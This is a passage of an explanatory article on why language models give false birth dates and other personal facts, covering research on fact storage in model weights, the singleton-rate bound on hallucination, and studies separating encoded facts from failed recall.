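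Later work has changed parts of this account. Meng and colleagues had supported their memory hypothesis by editing the weights of a single feed-forward part so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. In a test on 10,000 other facts, such edits produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But a new association can override an old one stored elsewhere, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported "surprising differences" between locating facts by tracing and editing them. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

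Models also differ in which parts store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that recall in the Qwen-based ones depended more on attention than on the feed-forward parts. The finding about the role of the name seems to have held up best. In both the synthetic biographies and the tracing experiments, recall works when the facts are available from the name's vector.

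### A direction for the year of birth

Language models appear to represent a birth year as a number. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They recorded each year the model gave, along with the activation vector at the end of the person's name, taken from a fairly low layer. Seven weighted sums of the vector's 5,120 numbers were enough to account for 91 per cent of the variation in those years.

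Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction, along which one can push the vector. Heinzerling and Inui did this while the model was answering a question about Karl Popper, the philosopher, who was born in 1902. These are the results for the direction that worked best for him:

| Strength and sign of the push | Birth year that Llama 2 13B gave for Popper |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
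| 0 (no change) | 1902 |
| +0.3 | 1929 |
| +0.4 | 1957 |
| +0.6 | 1968 |
| +1.0 | 2012 |

The year moves in jumps, but always the right way. Some other directions were less consistent, and one produced 1619 for a moderate push backwards and 1815 for a stronger one. Across 100 people who hadn't been used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the push and the year averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that pushing further forward never gave an earlier year.

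The directions aren't specific to births, since pushing along a birth-year direction also shifted the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that shift is reasonable because people born later tend to die later, but Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of it comes from a general representation of number size. They tested only English questions about well-known people.

They also fitted the directions to the years the model gave, not the true ones. A position along such a direction therefore indicates the year the model will give, which it could have recalled or guessed from the person's profession and period. If the same holds for little-known people, it would help explain why models can get the decade right and the year wrong, since a rough position can be enough to give the decade but not the exact year.

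### When there is nothing to read out

If the name's vector contains no birth date, the model still runs all its layers, and the words "was born on" still make a date likely to come next.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) offers a way to see which date or place comes out. It examined attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, in prompts such as "plays the sport of". Some heads draw mainly on the name and mostly favour the right attribute. Others draw on the rest of the prompt and favour attributes of the right kind, such as sports, without preferring the one that is true of this person. The contributions add up. In simplified form, the probability of a value $v$ is

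$$P(v) \propto \exp\left[\,n(v) + q(v)\,\right]$$

where $n(v)$ is the support that $v$ gets from the name and $q(v)$ is the support it gets from the question. If the name supports all values equally, $n(v)$ cancels out and the question alone decides. The value that most often follows such words then wins. For a place of birth, that tends to be a big city.

Guessing the most common value can sometimes give the right answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 13.7 per cent of the companies had their headquarters in New York, so a model that had learned nothing about anyone could answer "New York" whenever it was asked which city a person worked in and be right about one time in seven. Birth cities were evenly spread, so always guessing the same one would be right one time in 200.

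A birthday is a worse case still. If the model puts probability $p(d)$ on each day $d$ of the year, and the true day is equally likely to be any of them, its chance of being right is

$$\sum_{d} p(d) \times \frac{1}{365} = \frac{1}{365}$$

however it spreads its probability. It can answer "1 January" every time or pick a new date at random, and the result is the same. In the units of information theory, it lacks $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If the person's career narrows the year to a span of 18, as with the footballer imagined earlier, the full date takes 12.7 bits and a guess is right once in 6,570 times.

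When the possible values are not equally likely, accuracy depends on how the software picks a token. Suppose a model, given only a person's name, assigns three possible countries of birth probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and these match the true frequencies. Always choosing the most likely country is right 60 per cent of the time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities is right 46 per cent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). With either method, people from the two less likely countries are usually assigned the most likely one.

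The explanation so far assumes that an unknown name has no effect. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with 16,000 invented people who had never appeared in the training text. The best prediction for these people is still an even spread of probability. But as the model started to learn about individuals, it began to put high probability on particular values for the unseen people, and these values were nearly always wrong.

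Overconfidence raises the model's training penalty even when its accuracy stays the same. If the model puts half of its probability on one arbitrary day and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty for a birthday rises from 5.9, the level for no information, to about 6.6, but it is right just as often. Zucchet and colleagues recognised overconfidence by a penalty above the no-information level. It appeared at about the same time as the first correct facts, so they suggested that hallucination may be a counterpart of learning facts in this way.

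The idea of a memory that takes in names and returns facts suggests why. In the simplest memory of this kind, each stored name is a vector $k_i$ and each stored fact a vector $v_i$. Given a new name $k$, the memory returns

$$\sum_i (k_i \cdot k)\, v_i$$

The product $k_i \cdot k$ measures how similar a stored name is to the one in the question. For a name unlike any other, the memory returns almost nothing. But a new James Zhu shares part of his name with every James and every Zhu in the training text, so the memory returns a mixture of their birthdays, in which one may dominate. Zucchet and colleagues expect strangers to become harder to distinguish from stored people as a memory of fixed size holds more of them, but they didn't test this.

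The model was still less confident about people it had not learned about than about those it had. The third explanation, which is about familiar names, centers on whether a model can use such a difference to abstain. Teaching the model about the new people afterwards does not easily fix the problem, because in the same study this further training quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones. This damage also matters for the fourth explanation.

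### How much a name gives away

Resemblance between names helps in guessing a person's nationality. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much it helps, using 75,345 names from 99 nationalities, with at most 800 names from each. The test used about a tenth of these names. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given each name with a list of the nationalities and had to rank its five best guesses. For comparison, Inoshita trained a simple classifier that used only runs of one to four letters.

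| | First guess right (%) | Right within three guesses (%) | Right within five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, if all nationalities are equally common | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Classifier using letters only | 48.1 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.7 |

A guesser who doesn't have the name must choose among 99 about equally common nationalities, which amounts to 6.6 bits of uncertainty. We can calculate an upper limit on the uncertainty left by each ranking from how often the right answer came first, within three guesses or within five. On average, the classifier's ranking leaves at most about 3.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely nationalities. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking leaves at most 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four.

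The letters-only figure better measures how much a name reveals about nationality, because the classifier had only the spelling. GPT-4.1-mini may have recalled the nationality of some of the people, since many of the names belong to real people with some public profile, such as Natalie Cook, an Australian Olympic champion in beach volleyball. Both scores are also slightly too low because the labels overlap, with English and Welsh listed as well as British. When GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to reconsider its first answer, its most frequent errors included calling English people British and Tamil people Indian.

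In other errors, the model gives a value typical of the name instead of the true one. With the same prompt, it labelled Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan, as Indian; Claudio Nasco, who is Cuban, as Italian; and Carina Damm, who is Brazilian, as German. Each answer is a sensible guess from the name, and a better reading of the name would not have corrected it, because emigration and family history have separated these people from the places where their names are common.

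*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), also by Inoshita, used two prompts, each asking GPT-4.1-mini to list up to four famous people with the same or a similar name, and took the most common nationality among them as the answer. Accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent, and all three of those errors disappeared. Inoshita concludes that models are more reliable at recalling concrete examples than at reasoning from the form of a name. That may be true, but the prompts asked for people with "this exact name" as well as similar ones, so when given the name Matharu, the model could have recalled that same person. The gain may therefore come partly from facts that were already in the weights but that a direct request for the nationality had failed to retrieve.

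Knowing a person's nationality still leaves many possible birthplaces. All of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people were born in the United States, but a model that has learned this still has 200 cities to choose from. It needs another 7.6 bits of information to identify the right one, nearly as many as it needs for a birthday.

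## The first explanation: some facts are too rare to learn

If somebody's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no method of training can put it in the weights. The statistical argument builds on this to derive a minimum rate at which a base model will give false answers about such facts. Kalai and Vempala proved the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The result holds for any learning method, even if every statement in the training text is true.

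### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from any rule. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because that word is likely to come next. But a program that writes whole sentences about people's lunches by choosing likely words will nearly always write false ones.

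The 2025 version makes this exact. The correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a list of equally likely answers, independently of every other question. "I don't know" always counts as valid. The training text consists of $N$ examples, each a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". Later questions come up with the same frequencies as in the training text. A birthday in a fixed format has 365 possible answers, so the set of wrong answers, $E$, has size $|E| = 364$.

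### Counting what the text leaves out

Alan Turing found a way to use a text to estimate how often new examples from the same source will contain birthdays missing from it. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Imagine a training text with 1,000 examples, in which ten celebrities' birthdays appear 80 times each and 200 other people's birthdays appear once each. If you remove one example at random, its birthday will still appear in the other 999 unless it belongs to one of the 200. One example in five therefore has a birthday found nowhere else in the text, and the next example from the same source should contain a new birthday about as often.

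This share is the singleton rate:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered exactly once}}{N}$$

Here the estimate is 200/1,000, or 0.20, so about a fifth of future questions should concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. On average, the estimate is off by no more than $1/N$, although the error can be larger in any one sample by chance.

A model with a perfect memory would correctly recall the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once, because those birthdays are in the text. The number of such people can be used to estimate how many other people the text has missed, and even a perfect memory would not supply their birthdays.

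### From a missing birthday to a false one

A model could still answer "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't seen. To show that a base model won't do this, Kalai and colleagues compare generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid.

Their test of judgement mixes true answers from the training distribution with an equal number of random wrong ones. Any language model can take this test without further training. If the model gives an answer a probability above $1/|E|$, or 1/364 for a birthday, the answer counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. Writing $\text{err}$ for the share of false answers that the model generates and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for its share of mistakes on the test ("is it valid?"), they prove that

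$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max |V|}{\min |E|} - \delta$$

where $V$ is the set of valid answers to a question. For a birthday, there are two of these, the right date and "I don't know".

The proof considers two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model accepts a false date, it must have given that date a probability above 1/364, so it will generate the date at least that often, which is twice the date's weight in the test. The other kind of mistake is to reject true dates because the model gives each of them a low probability. Suppose it rejects many. If the model is calibrated, low-probability answers must make up as large a share of its output as they do of the training text. Each question has only two valid answers, which account for at most 2/364 of the output if both have low probability, so nearly all the other low-probability output must be false.

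The calibration condition is the term $\delta$:

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

$A$ is the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's output falls in this set with probability $\hat{p}(A)$, and answers from the training distribution do so with probability $p(A)$. Calibration usually means much more than the condition here, which involves a single threshold. For a calibrated weather forecaster, it should rain on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over all answers meets the condition here perfectly.

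After pretraining, $\delta$ should be small. If a model gave the answers in $A$ too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the penalty as that factor changes, so $\delta$ should be near zero once the penalty has reached a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. They also point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only indirect support, because choosing among four letters isn't the same task as producing a date.

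We still need the share of mistakes on the test for people the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues reason that an unseen birthday had no influence on training, so we can treat it as if it were chosen at random after training ended. Whichever dates the model accepts or rejects, it will then be wrong on half of that part of the test on average. Twice one half is one, so the model should err on almost the whole unseen share, which the singleton rate estimates.

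If the model spreads its probability evenly over a stranger's 365 possible birth dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just under the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so it gets half of the test wrong. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

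### The bound in numbers

Putting the pieces together, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min |E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The third term allows for chance in which examples end up in the training text. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and $|E| = 364$, the size of $N$ makes a great difference:

| Training examples | 2/364 | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
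|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.903 | none |

At this singleton rate, the theorem guarantees nothing below about 330,000 examples. $N$ counts only examples of this kind of fact, here birthdays, not every document in the training text, so 100 million is a large value for $N$.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every date in the training text. When asked about anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most about 0.20 with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20. The lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model is therefore between 0.18 and 0.20, so a better proof could not raise the lower bound much.

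In both the 2025 paper and its 2026 successor, Kalai and colleagues summarise the result for a general reader by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is looser than the theorem because it leaves out everything the theorem subtracts. It also suggests the wrong denominator, since the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. In the text with ten celebrities, 200 of the 210 people (95 per cent) appear once, but the singleton rate is 0.20. If instead 20 per cent of people appear once and the rest appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 20/820, or 0.024. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is then about 0.4 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent the summary implies.

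The error rate is weighted the same way, because it is a share of questions and a celebrity people often ask about counts many times. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the real rate will be higher, as Kalai and colleagues expect when the distribution of questions differs from that of the training text. If users mostly ask about famous people, the rate could instead be lower.

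### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models invent more when more of their training facts appear only once. They worked from the 2024 theorem, which calls such facts monofacts and has a smaller allowance for chance, $7/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.07 for the 10,000 examples they used. They treated the theorem as a guide to which quantities should vary together, but didn't check the inequality itself.

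In the simpler experiment, each fact was a line from the film database IMDb with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times and then sampled 10,000 lines. By changing how unevenly they copied the facts, they could set the share of monofacts anywhere from almost none to all. They used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, so they can easily continue from an actor in one film to the director of another.

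After training, each model generated 10,000 lines. The share of false lines rose roughly in proportion to the share of monofacts, from about 0 per cent when there were none to about 50 per cent when every fact was one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem's minimum rises twice as fast. But the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that minimum, and the models became less calibrated as the share of monofacts grew, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

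The second experiment is closer to the case of birth dates. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of fictional people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, field of study, job title and employer. They then trained four pretrained models on the biographies, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of GPT-2. The share of monofacts ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. With fewer monofacts, the models learned faster, invented less and answered more accurately.

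This supports the theory, but the result also has a simpler explanation. The size of the training set was fixed, so a set with fewer monofacts had more repetition and fewer different people. The models therefore had fewer facts to learn and saw each one more often, on average. Rarity matters under either explanation, but the experiment can't show that it works through the mechanism in the proof.

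Miao and Kearns then made a model less calibrated on purpose. Late in training the smaller T5 on data with 27.65 per cent monofacts, they repeated a random 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. The share of false statements in the model's output fell by about 40 per cent. For GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as most current assistants do, the same step increased the share of false statements. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating them at both the start and the end had no effect on any of the models.

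The drop of 40 per cent would do little for someone asking about a birthday. Miao and Kearns measured it on text that the model generated freely, without a name to start from. Repetition makes a model more likely to write about the people who appear most often in its training data, so more of what it writes is true. But a user's question fixes the person in advance. Miao and Kearns also tested this case by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checking the most likely completion. Accuracy on this test stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained normally.

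Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper. The direction of the effect holds up, but its size is harder to predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws on the theory to say that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate, provided the model is calibrated well enough. But when Miao and Kearns tried to turn the inequality into an equation, the coefficients changed considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. A singleton rate of 0.20 therefore can't be used to predict how often a particular model will hallucinate.

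### Birthplaces, birth years and facts that appear often

The theorem fits birthdays unusually well, but it fits birthplaces and birth years less well because a name or a career makes some answers much more likely than others. Even if all remaining answers are equally likely, the guarantee weakens quickly as their number falls. The table assumes 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 0.20 and a $\delta$ of zero. The last column is for a model that recalls every answer in the training text and guesses uniformly at random among the possible answers to the other fifth of the questions.

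| What the model has to choose from | Guaranteed minimum error rate (%) | Error rate with even guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 365 birthdays | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| 200 birth cities | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| 18 birth years | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| 3 countries | none | 13.3 |

The guarantee for birth years is weak mainly because the proof is crude when there are few wrong answers. The guesser is still wrong nearly as often as with birthdays. Guessing works better for countries, especially if the name makes one country more likely. With probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the error rate falls to about 11 per cent. Kalai and Vempala allow some unseen facts to be more likely than others, but their bound is weaker as a result.

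The argument also doesn't apply to facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of books and articles. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and indexes copy the titles, so few should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute these to poor models, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation from rarity.

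The 77 birth dates that GPT-4 missed in the test by McCoy and colleagues look more like the references than like one-off obituaries, because other websites copy Wikipedia biographies extensively and many of those dates probably appeared more than once. The singleton rate is a lower bound on errors. A real model's error rate can be far higher, either because the model never stored a fact, like the small model that Gu and colleagues trained, or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it, which is the second explanation.

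### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text answers 95 per cent of questions and has "I don't know" for the other 5 per cent. This model puts all its probability on "I don't know", so $\delta$ is 0.95 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero. A more useful model would recall every date in the training text and abstain on the rest. Its $\delta$ is about equal to the singleton rate, so the minimum is again about zero.

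Pretraining penalizes both models, and the penalty is infinite if the text gives a date to which the model assigned zero probability. This is why the theorem is about base models. In post-training, developers can accept worse calibration in return for fewer false answers, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated.

But poor calibration helps only if it takes the form of abstaining. The overconfident model described earlier, which puts half its probability on one arbitrary day, has a $\delta$ of about 0.50 for questions about strangers. This halves the guaranteed minimum, but the model is wrong just as often as one that spreads its probability evenly.

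Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this. They use the 2024 paper's framework, in which all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, but only a small fraction are. A model that gives any probability to unseen statements will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads the probability widely, most of it lands on false statements, and if it concentrates the probability on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. They also show that a larger training text doesn't solve the problem if the model still produces unseen statements. One of the original bounds had not ruled this out, because its error term grew with the size of the text.

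The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic or anything else a model can work out. The result therefore doesn't show that every new sentence is suspect. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, calling hallucination "theoretically inevitable" and adding that no training corpus of any size can hold all knowledge. Kalai and colleagues answer with a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In their article for lay readers, they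 write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

The reply is logically right, at least for birthdays. A model trained on incomplete text can't answer every question correctly, but it can decline to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims only, in its passage on missing knowledge, that gaps make hallucination "empirically likely", which Kalai and colleagues would hardly dispute. Their counterexample is much less persuasive as a guide to building an assistant. The program avoids errors because someone has fixed in advance which questions it can answer. A language model has no such list, so to abstain at the right times it would have to distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't.

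## The second explanation: the fact is stored but not reached

A wrong answer looks the same whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or stored there but not recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), researchers from Google and the Technion in Israel tried to tell the two cases apart. They concluded that the leading models had encoded nearly every fact in the test, and that most of the models' remaining errors were recall failures. If the same is true of birth dates, a model may often invent a date even though the right one is in its weights.

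### Separating storage from recall

The team's benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links something mentioned early in the text with something mentioned later. For example, one fact from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

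The researchers tested whether a model had encoded this fact by giving it the article up to the words "along with bassist" and having it continue. They also tried ending the same passage with a question about the bassist's name, because post-training prepares assistants to answer questions, not to continue articles. These passages were typically about 100 words long. They resemble the training text, so the model has a good chance of producing the fact if it is stored in the weights.

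To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four short questions. Two were direct questions about who the bassist was, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two were reverse questions about which band Paterson had formed.

Each model answered every question eight times. If $c$ of the answers were correct and $i$ were incorrect, the model passed when

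$$\frac{c}{c+i} > 0.5$$

Refusals and partly correct answers were scored as neither correct nor incorrect. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either test with the passage, and as known only if the model passed all four questions without the passage.

The team tested 13 models with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before answering. They tested encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it hadn't stored. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of facts.

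| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

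Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 per cent of the facts although it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent. Thinking cut these failures to 11 and 12 per cent.

A model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes two direct and two reverse questions, which makes failures look more common than they would be for an ordinary user. A model that can always name a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist fails. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for only about 65 per cent. Someone who asks only the direct question would therefore see a recall failure for about one encoded fact in six, rather than the one in three that fail the full test.

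The team also concludes that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. In their figures for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, size appears to help with both storage and recall. When answering without thinking first, the 1-billion-parameter version recalled 6 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter version recalled 47 per cent.

For little-known people, the most important comparison is between the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 per cent and 84.6 per cent of these encoded facts, respectively. It therefore failed to recall about 40 of every 100 facts from the least-visited pages, though it had encoded about 35 of those. Thinking helped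 more with facts from the least-visited pages and narrowed the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

### Asking for the name instead of the date

The reverse questions test a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues described three years earlier in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as who composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*, and gave each fact in 30 wordings. When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it was right 50 per cent of the time in the trained order and 0 per cent of the time in reverse, where it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

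Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with birth dates. Their models could give the birth date of an invented person such as Anya Briar Forger, but were almost never right when asked for the name of the person born on 2 October 1996. Some of these questions had several correct answers, because 100,000 people shared 67,200 possible dates, but choosing at random among the people born on that date would still have given the intended person about half the time. Accuracy also stayed near zero when the question gave all six facts about the person and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the training text put facts such as the date before the name.

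Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation. Training on Anya's biography adjusts the weights so that her name makes her birth date more likely, but it doesn't teach the model to predict her name from the date.

People usually give a name and ask for the birth date, and encyclopedias also put the name first. The reversal curse should therefore seldom stop a model from recalling a birth date it learned from a biography. But it could do so if the date appeared only in a list of anniversaries, where the date comes before the name.

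Models do much better at reverse questions when they only have to recognise the answer. In WikiProfile's four-option multiple-choice version, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The team infers that the weights link a question's subject and its answer in both directions, and that models fail only at producing the answer.

A model could also succeed at multiple choice without having learned the link from date to name. Suppose the question is who was born on 2 October 1996, and Anya is one of four names listed. The model can recall the date for each name and see which one matches, so it needs only the link from name to date that it learned in training. Without the options, it has no name to start from and has to choose among all possible names instead of four. Success at multiple choice is therefore good evidence that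 the fact is in the weights, but weak evidence that it is there in both directions. Berglund and colleagues gave the model no names to choose from and found no trace of the reverse link.

### Supplying the start of the answer

A hint smaller than a list of options can also help a model produce the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them write the rest. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

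The hint also makes the answer easier to guess. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

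This effect is real but modest. If a model always favours the correct start when it has stored the answer, and otherwise guesses at random, these figures imply it had stored the answer to between a fifth and a third of the questions. The other corrections may be due more to the information in the hint.

Birthdays would make a clearer test than cities. If the hint is "May", a model that has stored nothing about the person has only a 1 in 31 chance of guessing the day, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the date was in the weights.

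In practice, giving the hint requires already knowing the answer, and models rarely find the right start on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking helps when a question needs more than one fact. Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 which of two people was born earlier, using people whose birth dates it could state correctly 99 per cent of the time. When it had to answer at once, it was right for 71.1 per cent of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and for 52.3 per cent of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, which is barely better than chance. GPT-4 solved the problem when it wrote the two dates down first. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's own small models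 gave full birth dates almost perfectly but did badly when asked for the year alone, because in the American format the year comes after the month and day.

It is less obvious why thinking should help when someone just asks for a stored fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this using models that can answer with thinking on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions: SimpleQA-Verified, which covers a wide range of facts, and a selection from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

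Part of the benefit remains even when the thoughts have no useful content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Every extra token passes through all the model's layers, so even filler allows more computation before the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and longer filler made the results worse.

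With real thinking, the figures were 27.9 and 56.9 per cent on slightly smaller selections of the same questions, so filler seems to provide most of the gain for a single answer. Real thinking had a clearer advantage when Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers and checked whether any was right.

The rest of the benefit comes from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thoughts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining ones with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, it gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one when supplied with a list of the earlier kings that it had produced while thinking.

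The model may invent these related facts too. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check every fact in the thoughts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since they make errors more likely in both the intermediate facts and the final answer. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question to account for this, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

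This still does not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because recall may go badly throughout some attempts. But one could lead to the other. For example, a model asked about an obscure footballer might write that he made his debut in 1998, and then choose a birth year to match. If it invented the debut, the birth year has no basis either, even though the two are consistent. Keeping only the attempts with true intermediate facts raised accuracy to 31.3 and 59.8 per cent. This would be a roundabout way to correct a birth date, since a system that can search the web to check a footballer's debut can also search for his date of birth.

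### Little-visited pages and missing people

The WikiProfile team presents its results as a new view of the long tail, in which models have encoded rare facts but can't easily recall them. These results don't necessarily contradict the argument from rarity, because "rare" here means that few people visit the Wikipedia page. Other websites copy Wikipedia, so even a little-visited article may have appeared in the training text many times. The argument from rarity is about people like the village architect whose only trace is an obituary, and WikiProfile includes nobody like him.

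The team's selection of facts widens this gap. They discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions, which favours well-documented, unambiguous facts. They also checked by hand the facts on which each of four leading models had failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. Both steps make sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but they mean that "95 to 98 per cent encoded" applies to a carefully selected part of Wikipedia, not to what people ask about in general.

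Birth dates are almost entirely missing. The instructions for choosing facts exclude anything in the first clause of an article, and give the tennis player Liam Broady's birth date, 4 January 1994, as an example. Other dates were allowed. Birth dates are also hard to use in the reverse questions, because each question must have only one correct answer and many people share a birth date.

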